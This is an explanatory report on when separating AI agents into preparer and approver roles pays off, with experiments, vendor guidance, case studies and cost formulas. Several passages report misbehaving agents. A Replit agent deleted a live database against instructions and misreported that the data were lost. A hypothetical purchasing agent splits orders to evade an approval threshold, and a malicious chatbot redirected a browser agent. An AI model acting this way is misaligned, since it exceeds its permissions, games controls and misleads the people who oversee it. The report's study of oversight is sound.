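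For payments, how much extra carelessness an approver can offset depends on the share of errors it catches. If it catches half of the preparer's errors, the company is worse off than without an approver only if the preparer makes more than twice as many. A company can test whether mentioning a reviewer in an agent's instructions makes the agent less careful by running it with and without the mention. Overcompensation is harder to test because it happens among the managers, who may raise the payment limit or stop reading the bank statement because they trust the approver.

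### When two officials must agree

Organisations also use two-person rules against dishonesty, and economists have tested these rules with bribery games. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) had 192 participants play for money. A client could offer a payment to an official, who received three times the amount if they accepted it. The official could then do the client a favour worth 16 units, at a cost of 4 to the official and 24 to outsiders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

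In some versions, two officials had to agree. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice stood, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

A single official completed 25% of the possible deals. Two officials completed 47% when each received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. If each had independently agreed to a quarter of the deals, they would have completed only about 6%. Schikora attributes the higher rates to pairs being better at working out what was profitable over ten rounds. Pairs rewarded large bribes more often than single officials did, which kept the client paying.

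Other experiments on the rule have had mixed results. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) compared China and Germany in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* and also found more corruption when groups decided. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) required two people to agree before a bribe could be paid. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

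Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, noticed that the groups could talk in the experiments where corruption rose but not in the one where it fell. In Horten's own experiment, with 177 participants, two officials always had to agree, but only some pairs could chat first. Individual officials accepted about half of the bribes with or without the chat (52% and 50%), but both members of a pair accepted 41% of bribes with the chat and 25% without.

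Chatting therefore seems to have made the two officials vote alike without making either more corruptible. The correlation between their decisions, as used in the formula for two reviewers' shared misses, was about 0.56 with the chat and zero without it. The evidence is weak because it comes from a student's seminar paper, the players received snacks instead of cash, and the statistical test treated repeated rounds by the same people as independent.

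An intermediary may weaken a second check as much as direct conversation does. In another laboratory game, a two-person rule reduced bribery, but the benefit disappeared when an intermediary knew the lowest bribe an official would take. Agents have no use for bribes, but a preparing agent that is allowed to argue with the approver until it consents could weaken the same protection. Instead, the approver can give its reason for refusing, and a person can settle any dispute.

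### Acts that nobody can undo

Replying to Sagan, Bunn argues for larger guard forces because a site with enough guards can enforce a two-person rule wherever "a single insider could cause a catastrophe". People who handle nuclear weapons routinely work under such a rule, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person version.

Bunn's test is the size of the possible harm. A two-person rule is also easier to justify when the act is rare and irreversible. When acts are rare, checking them takes little total time. At Sydney's 6.4 minutes per check, a human approver would spend about four hours a month on 40 transfers of $200,000, and more than 5,300 hours on 50,000 emails. When an act is irreversible, there is no option to review it afterwards and undo it, which would be less burdensome.

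The Institute for Safe Medication Practices takes a similar position on drugs. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* responds to the 2019 review by defending independent checks when hospitals use them judiciously. The Sydney figures don't refute this, because policy there required a second check for 69% of the observed doses rather than only for the few most dangerous drugs.

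It is easier for checkers to stay alert when the act they check is rare than when the errors they look for are rare. Two officers who meet twice a year to open a vault know that the occasion matters, but a guard who watches every night for an attack that never comes has little reason to stay alert. Bunn lists complacency among the problems that security designers have to fight, and nuclear sites respond by staging mock attacks. A company whose staff approve thousands of sound payments in a row could similarly test them with an occasional false one.

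### What a software reviewer can copy

The evidence for the conditions under which a second check seems to work varies in quality, from small trials to DORA's professional judgement. An approving agent can meet some of these conditions more easily than a person can.

| Condition | Evidence | Can a software reviewer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The checker finds its own answer first | Simulated drug errors | Yes, if the system hides the proposal until the approver has recorded the amount and account number |
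| The checker completes every item | Opioid simulation | Partly, since a program can reject a blank item but not a careless answer |
| The checker understands the work | DORA's view of distant boards | Partly, if it can read the contract and the supplier's history |
| The two parties don't bargain | Bribery experiments | Yes, if the preparer can send only the proposal |
| The company reserves the check for dangerous or doubtful cases | Two-person rules and optional nurse checks | Yes for danger, less reliably for doubt |

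Nurses in Sydney met the first condition in about 1% of required checks, despite a detailed policy. Software can enforce the condition every time. That removes priming, but two copies of one model still share errors.

A policy gate can easily identify dangerous payments and send them to the approver when the danger depends on the amount or on whether the bank can recall the money. Doubt is harder to detect because the preparer has to recognise it, and agents often miss their own mistakes. A nurse who is unsure can call a colleague over, but an agent that confidently misreads a contract will not request a check. The company would need other signs of doubt, such as a new supplier, a changed account number or two records that disagree.

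## What do AI developers and standards bodies advise, and what do firms do?

Official guidance in Singapore also reserves the second check for dangerous or doubtful actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments. It also recommends approval for unusual behavior, such as an agent choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. IMDA revised the framework in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. AI developers write more about how to divide the work, and they are warier of adding agents.

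### Start with one agent

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that some teams spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well. In Anthropic's tests, multiple agents typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks. Anthropic gives no data behind that range, but it is similar to the nearly fourfold increase in turns that Kim and colleagues measured with an orchestrator.

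Anthropic recommends splitting an agent when irrelevant material crowds out what it needs, when agents can do research in parallel, or when jobs need different tools or conflicting instructions. For example, a customer's order history might add more than 2,000 tokens of irrelevant material to a conversation about a technical fault, while a separate agent could look up the order and return a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. That summary carries the same risk of losing a requirement as any other handoff.

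OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* also recommends getting the most out of one agent first. It suggests splitting an agent that can't follow complicated instructions or keeps choosing the wrong tool. OpenAI has seen some agents manage more than 15 distinct tools and others struggle with fewer than 10 overlapping ones, so it recommends giving tools clearer names and descriptions before adding agents. Anthropic treats 15 to 20 tools as a warning sign, but suggests first letting the agent search for tools as it needs them, which can cut token use by up to 85%. Both companies charge developers by the token, so advising them to use fewer agents goes against the companies' short-term interest, which makes the advice more credible.

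Part of Anthropic's advice seems to count against separate roles. It recommends dividing a job by what each agent needs to know rather than by type of work, so the agent that writes a program should also write its tests. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

Anthropic makes an exception for an agent that only verifies finished work, because such an agent needs little background. The invoice approver fits this description. The main danger is that the verifier stops after one or two tests pass, so Anthropic recommends requiring the full set of tests, including inputs that should fail. For the approver, one such input would be an invoice that is correct except for the account number.

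Verification doesn't necessarily divide authority. In Anthropic's sample program, the coding agent can write files before the verifier checks them. If the check fails, the agent tries again, for up to three attempts in all. That works for unreleased code, but a payment would already have been sent by the time the verifier checked it.

OpenAI's sample customer-service system divides work by speciality, and its order agent can both look up an order and start a refund. OpenAI also recommends rating every tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change data, whether the change can be undone, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The software can then pause before a risky call, which limits a single agent's authority without adding a second agent.

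### When compliance calls for a second agent

Microsoft's *Single agent or multiple agents*, part of the guidance on adopting agents that Microsoft introduced in December 2025, gives the clearest criterion for separating authority. It recommends that a company start with several agents if the job crosses a security or compliance boundary, different teams manage different parts, or the company expects the system to grow beyond three to five distinct functions. Its example of a compliance boundary is a financial firm where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. When a rule strictly requires such a separation, Microsoft advises skipping the trial of a single agent.

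Yet Microsoft also cautions that needing a planner, a reviewer and an executor doesn't by itself justify using three agents, since one agent can often switch between personas. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the first is about dividing authority and the second is about dividing work. Switching personas may be enough for criticising a draft report, but it doesn't separate the duties involved in making a payment.

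IMDA warns against a single "all-powerful" agent, though it doesn't prefer one architecture. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it recommends several agents with narrow roles. It also counts interactions between agents as a source of risk. For example, a support agent might offer refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. IMDA prefers limits in software to instructions in a prompt, and says an action should not go ahead if the human approver can't be reached.

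| Source | Starting point | Reason to split | Number given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One agent | Crowded context, parallel work, specialised tools or instructions | 15–20 or more tools as a warning sign |
| OpenAI | One agent | Instructions too complex, or tools too similar | No fixed limit; overlap matters more than the count |
| Microsoft | One agent for most jobs | Compliance boundary, separate teams, expected growth | More than three to five functions |
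| IMDA | Depends on the task | Narrower permissions for each agent | None |

None of these numbers measures transaction volume or the money at risk. Microsoft's limit would treat an agent that makes five payments a year like one that makes 50,000 if both had the same functions. The numbers are also rules of thumb drawn from experience, and Anthropic expects its own to change as models improve. The safest common advice is to add agents only for a specific reason. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) notes that teams sometimes choose a design because it sounds sophisticated.

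### Testing in four stages

A company that adds agents still has to find out whether they work safely together. Reid and colleagues propose four stages of testing for multi-agent systems within one organisation, each with more exposure to real consequences than the last. The right-hand column applies each stage to invoices.

| Stage | What happens | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Agents face simplified problems | Invented invoices with missing approvals |
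| Sandbox | Realistic conditions, full isolation | Copies of real records, no connection to the bank |
| Pilot | Limited real use with extra supervision | Small payments, each confirmed by a person |
| Full deployment | Normal use with monitoring | All eligible payments, with logs and alerts |

At each stage, the company looks for results that contradict those of the previous stage and investigates them before moving on. Close human supervision during the pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once the supervisors leave. A company could reduce this risk by recording what the agents were about to do whenever a person intervened.

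Reid and colleagues recommend comparing the system with a single agent, with a human team where data exist, and later with its own performance at launch. The single-agent comparison matters most for deciding whether to split. If three agents make four mistakes per 1,000 invoices, the company can't tell whether splitting reduced errors until it knows whether one agent makes three or thirty.

They also suggest a correction for the gap between simulation and real use:

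expected failure rate = p × n

Here p is the failure rate in simulation and n is a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. If 0.5% of simulated payments go wrong and the company chooses a factor of 3, it should plan for 1.5%, or 150 wrong payments in 10,000 instead of 50. Reid and colleagues don't give a value for n, so the 1.5% is a cautious assumption rather than a measurement.

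Rare failures are hard to find this way. If 300 simulated payments all succeed, the true failure rate could still be about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend deliberately creating difficult conditions, such as by withholding information, breaking a tool or inserting a faulty agent. In one invented example, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000, and the other agents order materials and schedule production to match. Testers would plant that error in a sandbox, add up the resulting costs and measure how long a manager took to trace the cause.

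In another test, the company checks whether its agents miss the same frauds by giving them all the same transactions, including new kinds of fraud, and comparing their answers. If the agents sometimes disagree about familiar frauds but all approve a new one, a second agent's review adds little protection against the new one. The same test on a preparer and an approver would show how strongly their misses correlate.

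A control can also change how the other agents behave. Reid and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that splits its orders into $9,999 pieces to stay below an approval threshold. The purchasing agent keeps the shelves full and the agent guarding cash flow meets its target, but the company loses its bulk discounts. Testing should therefore measure the company's total cost as well as each agent's success.

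Reid and colleagues regard an agent with a new prompt or tool as effectively a different agent, so testing is a recurring cost. Splitting an agent gives the company more agents to retest, along with their interactions. IMDA suggests scaling the review to the change, from a light one for small prompt edits to a full one for a new model. Neither source sets a pass mark, so the company has to decide how much risk it will accept.

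GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, also introduced coding agents gradually. In October 2025 it gave them only to its own staff, for use on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. During that period it built central logging and a list of approved tool servers, and then began extending access to other agencies.

### What companies separate in practice

The most detailed public accounts come from case studies that companies contributed to IMDA's framework. Dayos, a business software company, replaced its internal IT request system with an agent. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review the request.

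| Share of requests | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent proposes and the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 30% | Accounting-code updates, failed connections between systems | The agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it |
| 10% | Software releases, security and permission changes | People only |

An engineer therefore approves 300 of every 1,000 requests, and the agent acts on most of the rest without an engineer seeing them first. The new system took 45 days to introduce and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, before subtracting the cost of building and running the agent and the engineers' time. Dayos published no error rates.

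The tiers also need careful definitions. Access requests are in the lowest tier and permission changes are in the highest, but a request for access to the payroll database could be either. If the agent chose the tier, a single misclassification could remove the engineer from the decision. It would be safer to sort such requests using a fixed list of sensitive systems.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, limits a payroll agent without adding a second agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action and blocks any that the authorisation doesn't allow. The salaries and bank details stay inside that hardware, so a malicious instruction can't make the agent reveal them.

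In effect, the director approves the rules once a month and a policy gate enforces them. This takes much less time than approving each salary, but a limit on the total can miss errors too small to push the total over it. If the payroll is $1 million and the director allows a 5% margin, a $40,000 overpayment to one employee would pass unless another rule caught it.

At Bank of Singapore, part of the OCBC banking group, agents help establish where a client's wealth came from. They extract figures from tax and company documents, draft a memo and check it, but they can't start a job themselves or accept a client. People review the figures after the agents assess the documents, and again at the end. The important separation is between the agents that prepare the memo and the staff who decide whether to accept the client.

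MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of autonomy. The least autonomous agents get a light review. MSD won't enable the most autonomous ones until software can enforce its policies while they run. This resembles the principle that oversight should increase with scale, although MSD measures the scope of an agent's authority rather than the number of its actions.

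Sometimes better records are enough. Cyber Sierra, which automates security questionnaires, found that its agent relied on expired documents, much as the invoice agent relied on an outdated procedure. The company added version and expiry information so the software would supply only current ones. It also had a second model judge the answers and stopped the job if they failed three times. A financial institution in Hong Kong used the finished system to cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes.

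Published results like this one mostly compare agents with manual work. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* similarly describes a retail bank whose agents for writing credit memos raised productivity by 20% to 60% and cut the time for credit decisions by 30%. None of these companies reports how many errors occurred with and without a separate approver, so their savings don't measure the benefit of a split.

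### The person who approves thousands of requests

Several of these designs depend on a person reading what the agent proposes. IMDA warns that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale, and that people tend to trust a system too much once it has worked well for a while. It suggests tracking how often approvers reject or change an action and how long they take. A low rejection rate or a very short response time may mean they are approving without reading.

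Approvals can take more time than expected. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a month and 30% need approval, as at Dayos. At two minutes each, the 3,000 requests take 100 hours. At the 6.4 minutes that a second nurse needed in Sydney, they take 320 hours, about what two full-time employees work in a month. Spending ten seconds on each would cut the total to just over eight hours, but that is too little time to compare an invoice with a contract.

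A high approval rate doesn't prove that the approver is careless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are wrong, and no correct payments are refused. A careful approver who stops 80 of the wrong payments approves 99.2% of the total, while a careless one who stops 20 approves 99.8%. The rates differ by 0.6 percentage points, although the careless approver lets through four times as many wrong payments. IMDA gives no threshold for a suspicious rate, and this example suggests that no single threshold would work, because the right rate depends on how many proposals are wrong.

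The company could distinguish the careful approver from the careless one more clearly by planting errors. If it added 50 false invoices that were as hard to spot as the real errors, the careful approver would stop about 40 and the careless one about 10. The paying program would have to recognise the planted invoices and block them whatever the approver decided.

Companies can also reduce the number of approval requests. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, needs permission to edit files but not to read them, and that permission lasts for one session. Approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. If a later command looks suspicious, CodeBuddy requires new approval, even if the command resembles one the user has already allowed. It also explains complicated commands in plain language so users know what they are approving.

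Permanent approval saves time by turning one decision into a rule, so the rule has to be narrow. A company might let its agent pay a regular supplier's monthly invoice without asking, up to a fixed amount and to one account number. Changing the limit or the account should require a new approval. GovTech reduced interruptions in another way, by letting developers run agents in a sandbox where some commands need no permission because they can do little damage.

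### An agent that deleted a live database

Permission prompts work only if the agent can't act without an answer. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin had told it to make no changes without permission. He said the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent reported that the data couldn't be recovered, but Lemkin restored them.

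The agent could both decide to delete the data and carry out the deletion, and the only barrier was an instruction in its conversation. A second agent whose approval was required might have stopped it. A simpler control would have been to give the agent a test copy of the database and no permission to change the live one. Replit chose this approach afterwards, when its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. He said it was also working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

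Separating the databases prevents this accident without anyone having to review the agent's commands. Moving a tested change to the live database still requires approval, but that happens far less often than the agent's everyday edits.

Public incidents can't show how often such failures happen because, as Reid and colleagues noted in the same month, organisations have little reason to report failures that would damage their reputations. Tests can reveal some of the same weaknesses before anyone loses data. When Google and several Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a web browser, they built a malicious chatbot that told the agent to visit other websites. IMDA reports that the agent sometimes did. A list of permitted websites, enforced outside the model, would block those visits without a second agent.

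## At what volume and stakes does separation break even?

A list of permitted websites costs almost nothing each time an agent uses it, but a second agent costs money every time it reads a proposal. To decide whether that expense is worthwhile, a company can assign a monetary value to each effect of the split and add up the values.

### Building the formula

Suppose a company uses a single agent to make N payments a month. If a share p of them contain a damaging error and each error costs L dollars on average, the company loses N × p × L dollars a month. With 10,000 payments, an error rate of 1% and an average loss of $200 per error, it makes 100 errors and loses $20,000 a month.

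A separate approver stops a share d of those errors before the money leaves. If d is 50%, the approver saves the company $10,000. But the split also creates errors in a share q of all payments, for example when a summary leaves out a condition. If q is 0.1%, ten new errors cost the company $2,000.

The remaining terms don't depend on L. Each review costs c, including computation and delay. The approver also refuses a share f of correct payments, and each false refusal costs h to sort out. The company pays a fixed amount F each month to maintain the identities, permissions and logs. The values below are illustrative assumptions.

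| Effect of the split | Assumed value | Result for 10,000 payments |
|---|---|---|
| Errors stopped (N × p × d × L) | p = 1%, d = 50%, L = $200 | +$10,000 |
| Errors added (N × q × L) | q = 0.1% | −$2,000 |
| Running cost (N × c) | c = $0.10 | −$1,000 |
| False refusals (N × f × h) | f = 2%, h = $5 | −$1,000 |
| Fixed cost (F) | F = $5,000 | −$5,000 |
| Net gain | | +$1,000 |

Collecting the terms that grow with the number of payments gives

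net gain per month = N × [(p × d − q) × L − c − f × h] − F

The formula counts the second role both as a safeguard and as a possible source of error. Some models include only the errors it might add. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, multiply the reliabilities of agents that work in sequence, as in the earlier calculation for a chain of handoffs. This method does not account for the preparer's mistakes that an approver catches.

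### The break-even volume and the minimum loss

The part in square brackets is the average gain per payment before the fixed cost. In the example it is $0.60. The split breaks even when those gains add up to F, so

break-even volume = F / [(p × d − q) × L − c − f × h]

With a $200 loss, the gain per payment is $0.60, so the company needs $5,000 / $0.60, or about 8,300 payments a month, to break even. With a $20,000 loss, the gain per payment is $79.80, and about 63 payments a month are enough.

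With a $20 loss, the bracket is −$0.12. Every payment then adds 12 cents to the deficit, so 10,000 payments lose $1,200 on top of the fixed cost and 100,000 lose $12,000. If the bracket is exactly zero, the company never recovers the fixed cost either. Volume helps only if the bracket is positive, which requires the loss per error to exceed

minimum loss = (c + f × h) / (p × d − q)

Here the minimum is $0.20 / 0.004, or $50. This second formula works only if p × d is greater than q, meaning the approver stops more errors than the split adds. If they are equal, a larger loss per error makes no difference to whether the split pays off, and if q is greater, a larger loss makes the split worse.

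*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) contains a small example of that failure. A conventional program first classified 60 cases as fraud or not, and an agent then investigated them. The agent disagreed with the program in eight cases, correcting it in two and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in six, so p × d is 2/60 and q is 6/60. At those rates, the second opinion would not be worthwhile at any volume, although with only eight changed verdicts the true balance is uncertain.

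The agent in that test could replace the first verdict, whereas an approver that can only refuse has fewer ways to add an error. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) let reviewers keep, replace or escalate a proposal. One model replaced none of the correct proposals, and another replaced all 48. A stricter rule allowed a replacement only if a program could confirm both a violated constraint and a valid repair. This sharply reduced the damage and kept most of the useful corrections.

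### Changing one value at a time

The next table changes one assumption per row and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Minimum loss | Break-even payments, $200 loss | Break-even payments, $20,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 8,300 | 63 |
| Approver catches 20% (d) | $200 | Never | 253 |
| Error rate is 0.5% (p) | $133 | 50,000 | 168 |
| Error rate is 0.2% (p) | None is enough | Never | Never |
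| Human approver at $5 (c) | $1,275 | Never | 67 |
| False refusals are 10% (f) | $150 | 25,000 | 63 |
| Split adds no errors (q = 0) | $40 | 6,250 | 50 |
| Fixed cost is $500 (F) | $50 | 830 | 6 |

The price of a review hardly matters when each loss is $20,000. Using a human approver who costs fifty times as much as the software raises the break-even volume only from 63 to 67. When each loss is $200, the same change means the split never breaks even. A company with large payments should therefore focus on making the approver more accurate, while one with small payments also has to keep the cost of reviews and false refusals low.

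In the row with a 0.2% error rate, the split has no net benefit at any stakes, because an approver that catches half of the errors stops one per 1,000 payments and the split adds one per 1,000. A split that was once worthwhile could reach this point if a better model cuts the preparer's errors from 1% to 0.2% but the handoffs stay the same. The company should then either repair the handoffs or remove the extra role.

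The $5 for a human approver is the cost of the 6.4 minutes that a second nurse took in Sydney, at $47 an hour. People who approve software agents' actions often spend far less time than that, and catch less. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among a coding agent's approval requests. They caught it 13.6% of the time. An automated check, which Anthropic sells as part of its product, blocked 89% of the same commands.

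| Approver | Catches (d) | Cost per review (c) | Minimum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful person, 6.4 minutes | 50% (assumed) | $5.00 | $1,275 |
| Person who clicks after ten seconds | 13.6% | $0.13 | About $640 |
| Automated check | 89% | $0.10 | About $25 |

The hurried person has a lower minimum loss than the careful one only because ten seconds of work costs so little. With $20,000 errors, the careful person gains the company about $75 per payment and the hurried one about $7. In Anthropic's test, the catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 5%, an approver would stop one error in every 2,000 payments, while the split would add two. An automated check may catch obviously dangerous planted commands more easily than a subtly wrong invoice, so 89% is probably too optimistic for payments.

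### Which values can a company look up?

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) contains the closest published calculation. Its agents handled simulated customer-service requests for a shop, such as refunds and exchanges, and an added reviewer read the last few messages and accepted or rejected the result. The reviewer rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%), and cost $0.0079 per request. In a smaller airline test, it again rejected 61% of the wrong results, but 41% of the correct ones.

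Their break-even formula divides the added computing cost by the share of requests in which the reviewer stops a wrong result, after crediting any change in the number of tasks completed. Without that credit, the counts for the shop give a break-even loss of about 2 cents per wrong result stopped. Zhang, Xu and Chen note that this leaves out integration, maintenance, human review and the cost of withholding correct results.

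Adding only the cost of false refusals, at $5 each, raises the shop's break-even loss from 2 cents to about $1. That is still low because 60% of the agents' results were wrong, so the reviewer had many errors to catch. If only 1% of results were wrong and the reviewer's detection and false-refusal rates stayed the same, the break-even loss would be about $143, even with no handoff errors and no fixed cost.

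These results are difficult to apply to payments for another reason. The reviewer examined each request after the agent had finished, and a rejection didn't reverse a refund the agent had already made. d includes only errors that are stopped before they cause a loss.

| Value | What published work offers | What the company has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (p) | Mostly rates on difficult tests | How often its own agent errs |
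| Share caught (d) | A very wide range | The rate on real errors, before payment |
| Errors added (q) | Tests with deliberately altered handoffs | How often a condition is lost in its own process |
| Running cost (c) | Prices and token counts | The cost of delay |
| False refusals (f) | Rates from a few percent to 41% | The rate on its own correct payments |
| Cost of a refusal (h) | Almost nothing | Staff time, late fees and annoyed suppliers |
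| Loss per error (L) | Fraud surveys, which omit honest mistakes | The average after recoveries |
| Fixed cost (F) | Compliance costs for people | Setup, maintenance and retesting |

The cost of a refusal depends heavily on who deals with it. If the preparing agent can correct its proposal and try again, h may be a few cents. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the expected number of attempts as 1/s, where s is the share of attempts that the checks accept, so checks that accept 80% of attempts would require 1.25 attempts per accepted action on average. If a person has to call the supplier instead, h could easily exceed $5.

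A company can collect several of these values at once by recording what happens at each review. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends distinguishing errors the reviewer corrected, errors the reviewer accepted, correct results the reviewer changed, and unresolved cases passed to someone else. The first two give d, and the third helps measure f or q. The company also needs to know about errors that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, including deleting shared copies of code after misreading an instruction and attempting changes to a live database.

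Measuring small error rates takes a lot of data. In the example, a lone agent makes errors in 1% of payments. The split lets through 0.6%, 0.5% that the approver misses plus 0.1% that the split adds. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 7,800 payments under each arrangement. A firm that makes 63 payments a month would need more than ten years to collect that many under each arrangement, even though its split might pay if the losses are large. It would have to rely on simulated payments, old records and planted errors, and check whether its decision would be the same with a pessimistic value of d.

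### One fault in many payments

The formula so far treats errors as independent. But a wrong instruction or rule, such as the invoice agent's outdated $50,000 limit, can cause the same error repeatedly until someone discovers it.

Suppose that once a year a fault of this kind spoils 2% of payments for a month. At 10,000 payments a month, that is 200 wrong payments, or $40,000 if each costs $200. An approver with a separately maintained copy of the policy might have a 50% chance of noticing each one. If those chances are independent, an average of one wrong payment gets through before the first objection. The approver then saves about $39,800, provided that someone investigates the objection and stops the run. If people only reject each payment the approver flags and carry on, about 100 more wrong payments will get through.

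An approver that uses the same faulty rule saves nothing. If the approver has a 50% chance of sharing the fault, the expected saving is about $19,900 a year, or $1,660 a month. Including this saving lowers the break-even volume for $200 losses from about 8,300 payments to about 6,500. If p also includes these errors, the company will count them twice.

A fault in the approver or in a policy gate can also repeat. If a mistaken rule refused all 10,000 payments in a month, the false refusals would cost $50,000 at $5 each, more than the faulty payment rule would have cost. Testing a new rule on last month's payments before it takes effect would reveal most faults of this size.

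Repeated faults also make losses less predictable. A company that expects 100 separate errors a month will usually see between 80 and 120, so it can budget for them. If one shared fault adds 200, that month's total triples. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) consider how an insurer could price such losses. They show that spreading the risk over more jobs doesn't remove the part caused by a common failure, such as a faulty model update that affects every customer.

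The loss per error should include all the damage that one approval could allow, because a single action can cause many losses at once. During one of Anthropic's own coding sessions, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small groups of programs running on shared computers, but an automated check flagged the command first. If the lost work in each pod had been worth $20, reviewing each shutdown separately would have cost more than it saved, because $20 is below the $50 minimum. Reviewing the one command would easily have been worthwhile, because it could have caused a $40,000 loss.

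### Losses that nobody can reverse

L is the loss left after the company recovers what it can. If a bank returns 95% of the money from mistaken $20,000 transfers, and each mistake takes $100 of staff time, L is $1,100 instead of $20,000, and the break-even volume rises from 63 to about 1,200 payments a month. A delay that lets the company cancel a transfer may therefore be a cheaper protection than an approver.

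Whether an action can be undone was also the most informative of the five features that Xu, Dai and colleagues used to rank agents' actions by risk. Leaving it out lowered the rank correlation they report from 0.948 to 0.751, a larger drop than from leaving out the number of systems affected or uncertainty about the action. They couldn't test the ranking against real insurance claims for agents' mistakes because no history of such claims exists yet.

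The formula compares two ways of using agents, and at very high stakes neither may be acceptable. In the example, the split leaves 0.6% of payments wrong, so if each error costs $20,000, the expected loss is $120 per payment. If a careful clerk makes no damaging errors but costs $10 more per payment than a lone agent, the clerk is by far the cheapest choice, even though the split is better than the lone agent.

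Under these assumptions, and before fixed costs, a lone agent is cheaper than the clerk for losses up to $1,000. The split raises that limit to ($10 − $0.20) / 0.006, or about $1,630. For larger losses, the company should keep the clerk or find a much better approver. An approver that caught 95% of errors would leave 0.15% of payments wrong and raise the limit to about $6,500.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a similar result for an agent that can check a remembered fact before it acts. When a mistake would do little harm, the agent should act without checking, because no result would change its decision. When a mistake would do enough harm, the agent should skip the check and decline to act, because even a favourable result from an imperfect check would leave too much risk. The check is worth running only between those limits, and only if it uses few enough resources.

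Averages also understate the harm of a loss that the company couldn't survive. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $2 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $200, but only the $2 million loss could bankrupt a firm with $1 million in the bank. Xu, Dai and colleagues add a charge to the insurance premium based on the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. A company could similarly use a higher L for a loss that would threaten its existence, or set a limit that no agent may exceed.

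### Why more checks also refuse more good payments

Even when one approver is worth having, a second often adds less value than the first. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz explained why in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which compares organisations whose members sometimes accept bad projects and sometimes reject good ones. In what they called a hierarchy, every level must approve a project, while in a polyarchy any one of several decision-makers can approve it.

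If two people each approve a project with probability a, a hierarchy, which requires both approvals, accepts it with probability a², and a polyarchy, which requires only one, accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − a)². In an example with 10,000 payments, 100 are wrong. Each checker approves 98% of the correct payments and 50% of the wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Who must approve | Wrong payments made | Correct payments refused |
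|---|---|---|
| One checker | 50 | 198 |
| Both checkers | 25 | 392 |
| Either checker | 75 | 4 |

Requiring both agents to approve a payment halves the number of wrong payments but nearly doubles the false refusals. Letting either agent approve almost eliminates false refusals but lets 75 wrong payments through. A company that adds a second approving agent to clear a backlog, without requiring the two to agree, is using the either-agent rule in the last row.

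The two arrangements with two checkers differ only when the checkers disagree. In the 1985 version of the paper, Sah and Stiglitz suggest asking whether accepting just those cases would be profitable. Here the checkers disagree on 438 payments, of which 388 are correct and 50 are wrong. Refusing them all costs $1,940 (388 false refusals at $5 each) and prevents 50 losses, so requiring agreement is better if each wrong payment costs more than about $39. If a false refusal cost $100 instead, the threshold would be about $776.

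Checkers may also adjust their standards when others check the same work. Sah and Stiglitz show that, under their assumptions, people who must all agree should each set a lower standard for approval than people who can each approve alone, because a later check can still catch a mistake. Some apparent carelessness in a reviewer may therefore be sensible when a second reviewer follows. The company's d for an approver tested alone may not hold once another approver follows.

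Sah and Stiglitz later added the cost of each evaluation in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988). They found that an organisation should have fewer levels of approval when its proposals are better or its checks cost more.

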